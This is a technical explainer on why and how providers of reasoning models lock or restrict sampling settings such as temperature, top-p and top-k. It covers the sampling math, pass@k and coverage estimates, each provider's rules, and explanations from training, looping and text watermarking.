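# Fixed sampling temperature and decoding restrictions on reasoning-model APIs

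## What do temperature and the other sampling settings do?

Companies sell access to language models largely through an API, an interface that lets a customer's program send text to a model and get text back. The program can also send settings. Temperature, a number that controls how random the model's choice of words is, has long been a common one. Some providers now reject this setting for reasoning models, which write a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. An evaluator who sends such a model a test question with temperature 0.7 may get an error message instead of an answer.

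Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) list the launch of Claude Haiku 5.5 under 7 October 2026. On this model, temperature and two related settings, top-p and top-k, can each return a 400 error, the standard web code for an invalid request. The 7 August 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-5 mini behaved in much the same way. In the forum thread *GPT-5 models*, a developer who had requested temperature 0.2 posted the reply: "Only the default (1) value is supported." A request for 0.7 would fail for the same reason. Whether this matters to the evaluator depends on how these settings affect a model's output and what the evaluator wants to measure.

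### From scores to tokens

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and everything written so far. Decoding is the procedure that turns those scores into one actual token. The common method converts the scores into probabilities with a function called the softmax and then draws a token at random according to those probabilities. If token *i* has score *z*ᵢ and the temperature is *T*, its probability is

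$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Suppose the vocabulary has only three tokens, A, B and C, with scores 2, 1 and 0. At temperature 1, the exponentials of these scores are 7.39, 2.72 and 1. Dividing each by their sum, 11.11, gives probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The table repeats the calculation at a lower and a higher temperature. Its last column shows the effect of top-p, explained below.

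| Temperature | A (score 2) | B (score 1) | C (score 0) | After top-p of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.88, 0.12, 0 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.73, 0.27, 0 |
| 1.5 | 0.56 | 0.29 | 0.15 | no change |

Temperature changes how much more likely one token is than another, but not how the tokens rank. If token A is 2.7 times as likely as token B at temperature 1, it is 7.4 times as likely at 0.5 and 1.9 times as likely at 1.5.

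Top-p, also known as nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest group of top-ranked tokens whose probabilities add up to at least *p*, discards the rest before the draw, and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to 1. With top-p at 0.9 and temperature 1, A and B together reach 0.91, so C drops out and the other two rise to about 0.73 and 0.27. At temperature 1.5, A and B reach only 0.85, so C stays in. The table assumes that the software applies temperature first, which is common. Because the two settings interact, an experimenter who reports the temperature without top-p has not fully described the sampling.

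Top-k is a cruder method that keeps the *k* highest-ranked tokens, whatever their probabilities. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely token. It is the limit of the formula as the temperature goes to zero, and APIs that accept a temperature of 0 generally treat it as a request for greedy decoding. The output should then in principle be the same every time, but it may not be in practice. Anthropic's API documentation of early 2025 cautioned that results would not be fully deterministic even at temperature 0.

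Two more settings act directly on the scores. A frequency penalty lowers a token's score in proportion to how often the token has already appeared, and a presence penalty lowers it by a fixed amount once the token has appeared at all. The caller can also read, but not set, log-probabilities, which are the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to its tokens. They show how sure the model was of each choice.

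### Thousands of draws in one answer

All of this applies to any language model, but a reasoning model samples more tokens for each answer, and the caller sees fewer of them. According to OpenAI's guide to reasoning models (copy of 22 November 2026), a response can use anywhere from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens. The customer pays for these as output tokens, but the API does not show them.

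Each token becomes part of the text on which the next draw depends, so a change in temperature that has a negligible effect at one step can have a large effect over a long output. Suppose a model generates 10,000 tokens, and at every step it chooses between a good token and a bad one that scores 10 points lower. At temperature 1, the bad token has a probability of about 1 in 22,000 at each step, and the chance of never drawing it in the whole chain is about 64%. That chance is above 99% at temperature 0.7 and about 9% at 1.2.

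Unlikely tokens do less harm in real chains than in this toy case. Many steps have several acceptable continuations, so an unlikely token often does no harm, and a reasoning model can go back and correct a mistake. An unlikely token can also lead to the only approach that works. The toy case therefore suggests that long chains may be sensitive to temperature, but it gives no reason to think that a lower temperature is always better.

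In *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026) define a question's temperature profile as the probability of solving it in a single attempt, as a function of temperature. At temperature zero, with no other sources of randomness, every attempt comes out the same, so the profile is either 0 or 1 and an evaluator learns nothing by asking again. Above zero the attempts differ, so an evaluator can learn something from further attempts.

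### Many attempts at one problem

Pass@k is the probability that at least one of *k* attempts at a problem is correct. (This *k* is unrelated to the *k* in top-k.) If a model solves a problem with probability *p* in one attempt, then *k* independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*, so pass@k is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

How quickly this grows depends heavily on *p*. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) tested Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing programs, on 164 hand-written programming problems. The paper prints three of the problems as examples, which the 12-billion-parameter version solved in a single attempt with probabilities 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. For those three values, the formula gives the following results.

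| Problem | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| Middling | 17% | 84% | nearly 100% |
| Hard | 0.5% | 5% | 39% |
| Average of the three | 36% | 63% | 80% |

The last row shows coverage, the share of problems that at least one of *k* attempts solves, which is pass@k averaged over this tiny set. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) used the term this way in *Large Language Monkeys* and found that coverage kept rising with the number of attempts over four orders of magnitude. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software issues, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% with one attempt and 56% with 250. A follow-up paper, *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025), treats coverage as equivalent to the average success rate after *k* attempts and prefers the latter name because "coverage" suggests each problem either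 is or is not solved. That objection is fair, since a hundred attempts at the hard problem above will solve it about two times in five.

Nobody knows *p* in advance, so an evaluator has to estimate pass@k from a finite number of attempts. The obvious way is to make *k* attempts per problem and see whether any succeeds, but the result is very noisy. Chen and colleagues instead make *n* attempts, with *n* at least as large as *k*, count the number *c* that are correct, and compute for each problem

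$$1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The bottom of the fraction, C(*n*, *k*), counts all the ways to pick *k* of the *n* attempts, and the top, C(*n* − *c*, *k*), counts the picks that contain no correct attempt. Subtracting the fraction from 1 gives the share of picks with at least one correct attempt. Suppose a model makes five attempts and gets one right, and the evaluator wants pass@2. Six of the ten possible pairs leave out the correct attempt, so the estimate is 1 − 6/10 = 0.4.

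Chen and colleagues show that putting the observed success rate into the earlier formula gives an estimate that is too low on average. Here the observed rate is 1 in 5, so the estimate is 1 − 0.8² = 0.36. The bias arises because the formula curves downward, so an overestimate of *p* raises the answer by less than an equal underestimate lowers it.

Their own estimator is right on average, but individual estimates can be wrong. They used 200 attempts per problem for values of *k* up to 100. If the true success rate is 0.005, all 200 attempts fail about 37% of the time, and the estimate for that problem is then zero for every *k*. An evaluator who sees zero successes cannot tell whether the ability is rare or absent.

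The average attempt is the right measure for a customer who asks once, but not for someone who wants a working software exploit and can try a thousand times to get one. The same is true of valuable abilities such as proving theorems, since a mathematician can tolerate 999 failed proofs if a proof checker can reject them. Evaluators who look for the most a model can do therefore care about coverage. Their work is called elicitation, which means getting a model to show the most it can do in a test through better prompts, better tools, more attempts or other settings. Temperature is a natural setting to vary because the best value for one attempt may not be the best for a hundred.

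Averages can obscure the cases such an evaluator is looking for. In *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling*, Wu, Mirhoseini and Tambe (2025) gave Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download), a problem from the AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. At one temperature, it solved the problem in 2 of 1,024 attempts, both times by sound reasoning. Those two successes raise the average score on that problem by only 0.2 percentage points, too little to notice, but the problem counts as solved when measuring coverage at 1,024 attempts.

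But someone still has to find the two good answers among the 1,022 bad ones. Chen and colleagues describe pass@k as the result of having an oracle that already knows the tests pick the best of *k* attempts. Codex-S, a version of Codex with further training on correct stand-alone functions, solved 37.7% of the problems in one attempt and 77.5% when it had 100 attempts and the unit tests were used to pick the best one. When the researchers instead picked the attempt with the highest average log-probability, without running the tests, it solved 44.5%. A user who could not check the answers would therefore have missed most of the gain in coverage. Brown and colleagues say that coverage turns directly into performance, but they limit this claim to domains such as coding and formal proof, where a program can verify the result.

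Lucky guesses can also inflate coverage on tests with short answers, so high coverage is weak evidence that a model can solve the problems unless someone checks its reasoning. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 blind guesses, each number equally likely, would include the right answer about 64% of the time. When Wu and colleagues raised the number of attempts from 1,024 to 13,312, Qwen3-4B produced correct final answers to problems it had not solved before, but a check by GPT-5 found that the reasoning behind those answers was unsound.

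Coverage is therefore a better measure of usable ability on some tasks than on others. A person hunting for an exploit can run each candidate against a copy of the target and keep the one that works, so coverage is a fair estimate of what that person could get, apart from the cost of the attempts. But coverage could be far too high an estimate for someone with a hundred candidate laboratory protocols, only one of them correct, because they have no similarly easy way to test them.

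## Which settings do providers lock on reasoning models, and how?

Providers restrict decoding settings in four ways. Some APIs return an error if a request changes a restricted setting, as Anthropic's does for Claude Haiku 5.5 and OpenAI's does for GPT-5 mini. Others accept the new value but ignore it. An API may also accept only a narrow range of values, and some providers leave the setting open but advise customers not to change it.

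An API that silently ignores a setting is more dangerous for an evaluator than one that returns an error, which does little harm because nobody can mistake a failed request for a result. Suppose an evaluator makes a hundred attempts at temperature 0.2 and a hundred at 1, but the API runs all two hundred at 1. The two success rates will differ only by chance, and the evaluator may conclude that temperature has no effect on the model.

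How these settings are restricted can depend on where the customer buys access. For Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic's API rejects non-default values of temperature, top-p and top-k, while OpenRouter, which resells many developers' models, ignores these settings.

### OpenAI

OpenAI locked the settings on the preview of o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024. According to its documentation, it fixed temperature, top-p and the *n* parameter at 1, and the frequency and presence penalties at 0. At these values, none of the settings alters the model's probabilities, so the caller gets samples from the model's own distribution if the API does nothing else to the scores.

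The setting *n* is the number of responses the API returns per request. With *n* fixed at 1, an evaluator who wants a hundred attempts has to send a hundred requests and pay for the prompt each time. This makes pass@k more expensive to measure but does not change its value.

In January 2025, OpenAI's o3-mini rejected any request that included sampling parameters such as temperature, whatever their value. According to an error message a developer received later that year, GPT-5 mini rejected only temperature values other than 1. A program that always sends temperature 1 would therefore run on GPT-5 mini but fail on o3-mini.

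OpenAI then made an exception, starting with GPT-5.1 in November 2025 and reportedly continuing up to GPT-5.4. For these models, the API accepts temperature, top-p and requests for log-probabilities if the caller sets reasoning effort, which controls how much the model thinks before it answers, to "none". At any other level, the same request fails. The exception is of little use for testing a reasoning model, because the sampling controls work only when the model does not reason. For example, an experiment that compares temperatures 0.7 and 1 on GPT-5.2 has to run without the model's chain of thought.

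This exception mostly no longer applies in the GPT-6 family, because GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol have no mode without reasoning. OpenAI lists six effort levels for GPT-5.6, from "none" to "max", but its *GPT-6 Astra* model page lists only five for Astra, the company's most capable model, starting at "low". OpenAI also rules out "none" for GPT-6.1 Sol, which it presents as nearly as good as Astra at a lower cost.

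The clearest evidence that Astra rejects a temperature setting is a fault reported by LiteLLM, which makes software for calling many providers' models in one format. LiteLLM's rule for adjusting requests to OpenAI's reasoning models applied only to names beginning with "gpt-5", so requests to Astra kept the customer's temperature and OpenAI rejected them. LiteLLM was describing a fault in its own product and had good reason to get the cause right. EvoLink, which sells model access, also lists temperature, top-p and log-probabilities as rejected on Astra, though a vendor's blog is weak evidence by itself.

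GPT-6.1 Terra may be an exception because OpenAI still lists "none" among its effort levels. GPT-5.2 accepted a temperature at that level, but it is unclear whether Terra does. Anyone with an account could check with a single request.

### Anthropic: from a partial lock to a general one

Anthropic adopted a similar rule in steps. Its API has long accepted temperatures from 0 to 1, with a default of 1, so an evaluator could make Claude's output less random than the default but not more. OpenAI's API accepts values up to 2 on models without a lock. In February 2025, Anthropic changed the starting temperature in its web console from 0 to 1 to match its API.

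The same month, Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 3.7, its first model with extended thinking, a mode in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. According to Anthropic's *Building with extended thinking* (copy of 23 April 2026), callers who turn thinking on cannot change temperature or top-k and can set top-p only between 0.95 and 1. Anthropic began allowing this range on 22 May 2025, and its announcement that callers "can now set" top-p implies that they could not do so before.

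Within this range, the caller has very little control over any single token's probability. A top-p of 0.95 discards at most 5% of the total probability, so the remaining tokens become at most about 1.05 times as likely as before. In the previous section's three-token example, a top-p of 0.95 changes nothing at temperature 1, because the first two tokens have a combined probability below 0.95 and the third is therefore kept. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 in that example made the first token much more likely.

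On the same day, Anthropic lowered the default top-p from 0.999 to 0.99 for all models to improve answers and reduce tool-use errors. Small changes to the unlikely tokens can still add up over a long chain. At a step where the likeliest token has a probability of 99.5% and the only alternative has 0.5%, the old default keeps the alternative, but the new one drops it because the likeliest token alone exceeds the 0.99 threshold. If a chain contains a thousand such steps, the model will take the alternative at least once in more than 99% of chains under the old default, and never under the new one.

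The new top-p default excludes unlikely tokens that would be mistakes, but it also excludes any that would have started a correct approach, however many times the model is sampled. Anthropic told customers that they could restore the old behaviour by setting top-p to 0.999. Customers who did not set top-p got different sampling from the same model before and after 22 May.

Anthropic next stopped users from setting temperature and top-p in the same request. The rule began with Claude Opus 4.1, released on 5 August 2025, and continued with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September. On Claude Haiku 4.5, released in October, setting both returns a 400 error. An evaluator could still lower the temperature with thinking off, but could no longer run a test that specified both settings, such as temperature 0.6 with top-p 0.95.

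Claude Opus 4.7 introduced the general lock on 16 April 2026, rejecting any non-default temperature, top-p or top-k with a 400 error. In the forum thread *Anyone else hit breaking changes migrating from Opus 4.6 to 4.7?*, a developer complained that such a large change should have come with advance notice, and asked how to replace temperature 0 in applications that needed nearly repeatable output.

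Anthropic then extended the rule to the rest of its models. It kept the rule for Claude Opus 4.8 in May and applied it to Claude Sonnet 5, released on 30 June. The restrictions on Claude Fable 5, released earlier in June, match those of Claude Opus 5. In August, Anthropic also removed the three parameters from the main functions of its Python library. The small and cheap Haiku line was the last to get the rule, with Haiku 5.5 on 7 October. Every current line had lost its sampling settings in just under six months.

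For the newest models, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* (copy of 25 November 2026) tells developers to omit all three settings and refers them to a separate list of the values that cause an error, so some values must still be accepted, presumably the defaults. Mythos 5.2 has the same capabilities as Fable 5.2, but Anthropic offers it only to organisations it has verified, for example for cybersecurity work. The same sampling rule applies to both models, so evaluators with access to Mythos 5.2 still cannot control its temperature.

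Claude Opus 5.5 almost certainly has the same lock as Opus 5. Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* (copy of 28 November 2026) lists the model's new features and the changes since Opus 5 that can break existing code, but does not mention sampling, which suggests that the restrictions have not changed. RubyDoc.info's *Class*, a reference page for Anthropic's Ruby library, also marks top-p and top-k as deprecated because models released after Opus 4.6 do not support setting top-p and do not accept top-k.

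The April 2026 rule changed very little for people who test Claude with thinking on. Temperature and top-k were already locked in that mode, so the rule removed only the narrow range allowed for top-p. It had a larger effect in the mode without thinking, where temperature had worked normally. Anthropic is stricter here than OpenAI was with GPT-5.2, because Opus 5 can run without thinking at most effort levels, but its temperature stays locked even then.

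Some older Claude models still accept non-default values for temperature, top-p and top-k. In a release note of 3 November 2026 about watermarks in generated text, Anthropic describes what may happen when a request to Claude Sonnet 4.6 uses such a value, which implies that the request does not fail. But older models do not stay available for long. Anthropic withdrew Opus 4.1 in August 2026 and scheduled the retirement of Sonnet 4.5 for 30 November.

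### Other controls that Anthropic removed

Anthropic removed temperature along with several other controls. Its *Claude Sonnet 5.5 migration guide* lists five settings that return a 400 error on a model released in September 2026: sampling parameters, thinking budgets, prefill, forced tool choice and the option to disable thinking.

A thinking budget was a maximum number of tokens for the model's reasoning. The caller could choose any number from 1,024 upwards, although Anthropic described it as a target that the model might not follow exactly. Anthropic discouraged budgets starting with Opus 4.6 and rejected them starting with Opus 4.7. Their replacement, the effort setting, was introduced in November 2025 and has five levels on Fable 5.2, from "low" to "max".

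Effort is a less exact control than a token budget. A budget of 8,000 tokens means much the same thing on two models, but the meaning of "high" depends on how the provider trained each one. Anthropic reports that Opus 5.5 tends to think more per turn than Opus 5 at the same effort level, most of all at the two highest levels. The default is "medium" on Opus 5.5 and "high" on Opus 5 and Fable 5.2, so an evaluator who doesn't set the level compares Opus 5.5 with the other two at different levels.

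Prefill is text that the caller writes as the beginning of the model's response. An evaluator could use it to start the model on a particular approach or to force an answer into a fixed format. Anthropic never allowed prefill with thinking on in the models covered by its extended thinking guide. It dropped prefill entirely on Opus 4.6 in February 2026, two months before it locked the sampling settings. Haiku 4.5 still accepted prefill with thinking off, but Haiku 5.5 rejects it even with thinking off, according to Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 5.5 migration guide* (copy of 24 November 2026).

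Only some models still let callers turn thinking off. Fable 5 never had the option. Opus 5 allows it at effort "high" or below, but Opus 5.5 doesn't allow it at all. Sonnet 5.5 rejects the old instruction to disable thinking but accepts a new one that turns off thinking before the answer, also at "high" or below. Haiku 5.5 can still run without thinking. On some models, callers used to avoid thinking by asking for a direct answer in the prompt, which usually worked on Fable 5.1. In Anthropic's tests, such a request did not stop Fable 5.2 from thinking at "medium" effort or above.

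Forced tool choice lets a caller require the model to use a tool, such as a calculator or a search function, in its next step. Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Fable 5.2 reject it. Haiku 5.5 accepts it but calls the tool without thinking first, so forced tool choice is a poor way to test how well the model reasons about tools.

Fable 5.2 also restricts how a caller can edit an earlier conversation. The API returns the model's reasoning in encrypted blocks, which the caller's program sends back with the next message so that the model can build on them. If the program has changed the system prompt, the tools or any message before such a block, the request fails by default. The caller can instead have the API drop the affected blocks, and the model then continues without that reasoning. An evaluator can still send the same conversation many times to collect different continuations, but cannot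 edit an early message and keep the reasoning that came after it.

### Google, DeepSeek and others

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, accepts some settings but ignores them. According to its documentation for R1, the reasoning model it released in January 2025, setting temperature, top-p or the two penalties would have no effect but would not cause an error, so that existing software would keep working. DeepSeek later applied the same rule to the thinking mode of its general models. Requests for log-probabilities, however, failed.

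Moonshot, another Chinese developer, fixed the values and published them. For Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, it set temperature to 1 with thinking on and 0.6 with thinking off, set top-p to 0.95 in both modes, and rejected any other values. Evaluators could therefore report the settings, though they could not change them. Locked settings can still alter a model's output distribution, since a top-p of 0.95 discards up to 5% of the probability at each step.

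When Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025, it strongly recommended that developers leave the temperature at 1, but the API still accepted other values. Evaluators could therefore test the model at other temperatures, which OpenAI and Anthropic rule out, though Google's advice suggests that low temperatures may give poor results.

For Grok 4, released in July 2025, xAI rejected the presence penalty, the frequency penalty, and custom stop sequences, which are strings that end a response when the model writes them. Its list of unsupported settings did not include temperature.

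Alibaba and Mistral publish recommended values for their open-weight models. In April 2025, Alibaba recommended temperature 0.6, top-p 0.95 and top-k 20 for Qwen3's thinking mode and warned against greedy decoding. In June 2025, Mistral recommended temperature 0.7 and top-p 0.95 for Magistral Small. Users who run these models on their own computers control the decoding, so neither company can enforce its recommendations on them.

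These six companies' rules date from the release of particular models, and most have since released newer ones. The rules show what kinds of restriction exist, but an evaluator should check the current documentation before designing a test.

### What the documentation leaves open

Locked settings are easier to work with when the provider states exactly what it has locked, as OpenAI did for o1 and Moonshot did for Kimi K2.5. Anthropic's recent guides tell developers to leave the settings out, which fixes them at their defaults, without restating what those are. The defaults are probably temperature 1 and top-p 0.99, but the top-p figure comes from a May 2025 announcement, and Anthropic has changed a default before and could do so again.

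The providers also do not state whether the hidden reasoning and the final answer use the same settings. A provider might sample the reasoning at temperature 1 to encourage exploration, then sample the answer at a lower temperature to reduce errors in copying out the result. Moonshot sets different temperatures for Kimi K2.5's reasoning and non-reasoning modes, which shows that a provider may want different values for text with and without reasoning, although neither mode changes temperature within a response.

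An outsider would find this hard to detect. Anthropic never returns the raw reasoning of Fable 5, and a caller who sees only a summary cannot measure how much the original reasoning varied between attempts. Log-probabilities would help, but OpenAI does not return them for its reasoning models.

It is also unclear whether the effort setting affects sampling. The natural reading is that a higher level makes the model think for longer without changing how it samples each token. But the published descriptions don't rule out a change in temperature between levels, in which case a caller who raised the effort would change both the length of thinking and the temperature.

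The table lists the rules by provider and date. Where a rule came with a model, the date is the model's release date. A full date marked "copy" refers to a later version of the documentation. "Sampling settings" means temperature, top-p and top-k.

| Provider | Model | Setting | Form of restriction | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | o1 (preview) | Temperature, top-p and *n* fixed at 1, penalties at 0 | Error | September 2024 |
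| OpenAI | o3-mini | Temperature, top-p | Error | January 2025 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5 mini | Temperature other than 1 | Error | August 2025 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4 | Temperature, top-p, log-probabilities | Error unless effort is "none" (reported) | From November 2025 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | Temperature, top-p, log-probabilities | Error (reported by other companies) | September 2026 |
| Anthropic | Models before Opus 4.7, thinking on | Temperature, top-k | Error | Copy of 23 April 2026 |
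| Anthropic | Models before Opus 4.7, thinking on | Top-p | Range of 0.95 to 1 | 22 May 2025 |
| Anthropic | Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5, Haiku 4.5 | Temperature and top-p together | Error | August to October 2025 |
| Anthropic | Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 | Non-default sampling settings | Error | April and May 2026 |
| Anthropic | Sonnet 5 | Non-default sampling settings | Error | 30 June 2026 |
| Anthropic | Opus 5.5 | Sampling settings | Error (inferred from the general rule) | September 2026 |
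| Anthropic | Sonnet 5.5 | Sampling settings | Error | September 2026 |
| Anthropic | Haiku 5.5 | Sampling settings | Error | Copy of 24 November 2026 |
| Anthropic | Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2 | Sampling settings | Error for some values | Copy of 25 November 2026 |
| DeepSeek | R1 | Temperature, top-p, penalties | Ignored | January 2025 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2.5 | Temperature, top-p | Error for any but the published values | January 2026 |
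| Google | Gemini 3 | Temperature | Advice to keep 1 | November 2025 |
| xAI | Grok 4 | Penalties, stop sequences | Error | July 2025 |
| Alibaba | Qwen3, thinking on | Temperature, top-p, top-k | Advice | April 2025 |
| Mistral | Magistral Small | Temperature, top-p | Advice | June 2025 |

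## Why do providers lock them?

Providers document their sampling rules in much more detail than their reasons for them. Google has given a technical reason for not changing the temperature. Anthropic mostly tells developers what to do instead, and OpenAI does not appear to have explained the lock on o1. The remaining explanations, including the one about watermarks, are inferences by outsiders.

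### What the providers have said

Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* says that earlier models often benefited from a change in temperature, but that Gemini 3's reasoning is "optimized for the default setting" of 1.0. Google warns that a lower value may make the model loop, repeating the same text, or perform worse, particularly on complex mathematics. Its prompting guide for the same model also makes the weaker claim that Gemini 3 does not "necessarily benefit" from a different temperature. Google's *What's new in Gemini 3.5 Flash* also advises leaving top-p and top-k at their defaults.

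Google has since gone beyond advice on Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, where the API ignores all three settings. In July 2026, it told developers that future models will return an error instead. It gave no reason for the stricter rule. For more predictable output, it suggests a system instruction with explicit rules. The *Developer's guide to Gemini 3.6 Flash* recommends setting the thinking level or using a JSON schema, which forces the output into a fixed format.

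Anthropic similarly tells developers to "use prompting to guide the model's behavior" instead, according to the blog AI Beat (2026), which quotes its migration guide for Claude Opus 4.7. AI Beat adds that Anthropic considers the settings a poor abstraction for controlling output. That would be a reason to remove them, but the blog does not quote Anthropic here and may be giving its own interpretation. Another developer guide, *Opus 4.7 Breaking Changes, Bedrock GA & Vision Guide* (2026), repeats Anthropic's caution that temperature 0 never guaranteed identical outputs. This does not justify removing the setting, since nearly repeatable output is still useful.

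Prompting can't fully replace temperature. A prompt changes the scores the model gives to tokens, so it can change which token ranks first, while temperature never changes the ranking. A prompt is the better way to get shorter or more formal answers. But no prompt makes the API pick the most likely token at every step, and a JSON schema can fix an answer's fields but still let their contents vary.

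OpenAI has not explained these restrictions, so its customers have had to guess at the reason. In the forum thread *Why is the temperature and top_p of o1 models fixed to 1*, a developer who had gotten the best code from several companies' earlier models at temperature 0 asked why a reasoning model should run at 1. One reply suggested that OpenAI might change the temperature between stages of the reasoning, which its documentation does not rule out.

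### The training argument

"Optimized for the default setting" plausibly means that Google trained Gemini 3 at temperature 1, though Google does not describe the training in these guides.

Developers train reasoning models largely by reinforcement learning. The model makes many attempts at a problem, a program or another model scores them, and the training makes the tokens of high-scoring attempts more likely. The attempts come from sampling at some temperature *T*₀, so the training tries to maximise

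$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\theta,T_0}}[r(y)]$$

Here *y* is an attempt, *r*(*y*) is its reward, and π is the distribution of attempts from a model with parameters θ at temperature *T*₀. The formula gives the average reward at *T*₀ and does not measure performance at any other temperature.

Suppose training at temperature 1 leaves a model with a 60% chance of moving on after a certain kind of step and a 40% chance of checking its work first. At temperature 0.5 the chance of checking falls to 31%, at 0.2 it falls to 12%, and under greedy decoding the model never checks. If 40% was about right, a caller who sets the temperature to 0.2 makes the model reason worse, even though its weights are the same.

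The argument applies only where the model still spreads its probability over several tokens, because a moderate change in temperature makes almost no difference when training has made the model almost certain of the next token.

The training argument also doesn't show that *T*₀ is the best temperature for the finished model. Training is never complete, and a slightly lower temperature could suppress remaining mistakes. The formula also rewards the average attempt, so it gives no particular reason to expect coverage to be highest at *T*₀. The argument is a good reason to make *T*₀ the default and warn users about changing it, but a weak reason to refuse every other value.

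### Looping at low temperature

Google's warning about looping is better supported, because outsiders can test it on open-weight models. DeepSeek's model card for R1 recommends a temperature between 0.5 and 0.7, preferably 0.6, to prevent endless repetition and incoherent text. Alibaba's model card for Qwen3 also recommends 0.6 and warns that greedy decoding can cause endless repetition and worse performance. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) reports that providers usually recommend temperatures from 0.6 to 1, and adds a second reason, to let the model explore alternative lines of reasoning.

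*Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often nine open-weight reasoning models looped at six temperatures from 0 to 1. Each model answered each of 60 AIME problems 20 times at every temperature. A response counted as looping if the same run of 30 consecutive words or tokens appeared in it at least 20 times.

Every model looped at low temperature, and looping largely disappeared at higher temperatures. Rates varied widely between models. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs looped in 76% of responses at low temperature, and the 32-billion-parameter version in 37%. With greedy decoding (temperature 0), OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of responses, while QwQ-32B, the larger model whose outputs it was trained on, looped in 4%. Most models looped more on harder problems. At temperature 0, OpenThinker3-1.5B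 looped in 51% of responses to the 20 hardest problems and 13% of responses to the 20 easiest.

Pipis and colleagues trace looping to errors in what a model has learned. Suppose that in the training text, the author takes the correct next step in a proof 70% of the time and restates an earlier fact 30% of the time. The model easily learns to restate, but it can't tell the correct step from four wrong ones. It can do no better than split the 70% equally among the five steps, giving each 14%. Restating, at 30%, becomes the model's most likely action, even though the author usually takes the correct step.

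Lowering the temperature then makes the problem worse:

| Temperature | Chance of restating | Chance of trying one of the five steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 70% |
| 0.5 | 48% | 52% |
| 0.2 | 90% | 10% |
| 0 (greedy) | 100% | 0% |

The researchers reproduced this situation in an artificial task, in which a small model had to navigate a graph with five branches. Under greedy decoding, it reached the goal 5.48% of the time, well below the 20% expected from choosing a branch at random, because it kept returning to the start. In a second version, where the training examples included some wrong turns, accuracy rose from near zero under greedy decoding to about 72% at temperature 1, but the responses were 2.7 times as long as those of a model that had learned the task perfectly. Pipis and colleagues therefore call temperature a stopgap, because it breaks the loop without teaching the model the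 correct step.

Looping also occurred where no step was hard to learn. In another version of the task, the ideal model would choose among the five branches at random each time. The trained model slightly favored one or two of them and continued to do so on later visits, so greedy decoding repeatedly sent it down the same wrong branches. Accuracy was 44% under greedy decoding and about 99% at the positive temperatures tested. Loops also tend to reinforce themselves, because real models assign a passage a higher probability each time they repeat it.

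The evidence on loops supports a minimum temperature better than a single fixed one. A provider worried only about loops could reject values below 0.6 and allow the rest. The evidence also comes from models of at most 32 billion parameters, and the larger ones generally looped less, so the most capable closed models may rarely loop even at temperature 0. But customers give those models harder problems, which could make loops more common. Outsiders can't measure how often a model loops at low temperatures if its provider doesn't let them lower the temperature.

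Some users doubt that temperature 1 is best even where Google recommends it. In the forum thread *Gemini 3.1 pro preview & temperature setting tooltip*, a developer complained that at 1.0 the model made many unrequested changes to code, removing logic and creating bugs. This is one person's experience without a controlled comparison. But this failure is different from looping, and a temperature that prevents loops in long mathematical reasoning could still be too high for careful code edits.

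### The watermark argument

A text watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that lets someone with a secret key estimate whether a particular model wrote a text. Anthropic announced one for Claude in August 2026 to comply with the EU AI Act. According to Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026), the watermark changes only the source of the random numbers used to choose between plausible tokens. The new numbers come from the key and the preceding few words. They look random to a reader, but anyone with the key can check the text against them.

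Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist, proposed an early scheme of this kind in 2022. The key gives each candidate token a number *r* between 0 and 1, and the sampler takes the token with the highest value of

$$r^{1/p}$$

where *p* is the token's probability. Averaged over all possible numbers, each token still comes up with probability *p*. But the chosen tokens tend to have high values of *r*, and a detector looks for that excess. Claude's watermark is a version of SynthID-Text, a Google DeepMind method that uses a different selection rule on the same principle.

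The three-token example from the first section shows why the sampler matters. Suppose the key assigns 0.5 to token A, 0.9 to B and 0.6 to C. At temperature 1, the formula yields 0.35 for A, 0.65 for B and almost 0 for C, so the sampler picks B, and B's high number counts as evidence of the watermark. At temperature 0.5, A has 0.45 and B has 0.41, so the sampler picks A. At temperature 0, it picks A regardless of the key, so the text contains no trace of the watermark.

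A release note of 3 November 2026 warns that text from Claude Sonnet 4.6 might not carry Anthropic's watermark if the request sets temperature, top-p or top-k to a non-default value. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* repeats the warning for six older models, including Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Haiku 4.5. It gives no such warning for Opus 4.7 or any later model, all of which have these settings locked. The locks therefore make the watermark more reliable.

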